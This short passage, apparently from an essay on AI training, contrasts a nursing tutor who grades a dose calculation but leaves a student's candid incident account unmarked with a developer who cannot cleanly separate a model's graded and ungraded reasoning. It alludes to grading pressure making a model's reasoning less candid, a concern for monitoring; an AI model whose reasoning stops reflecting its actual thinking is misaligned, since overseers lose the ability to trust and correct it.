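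Grading content is safer when the graded text is separate from the text meant to be candid. A nursing tutor can mark a student's working for a dose calculation and leave the student's account of giving a tablet late unmarked. A developer can't separate the two as cleanly, because habits a model learns in graded reasoning may spread to its ungraded reasoning.
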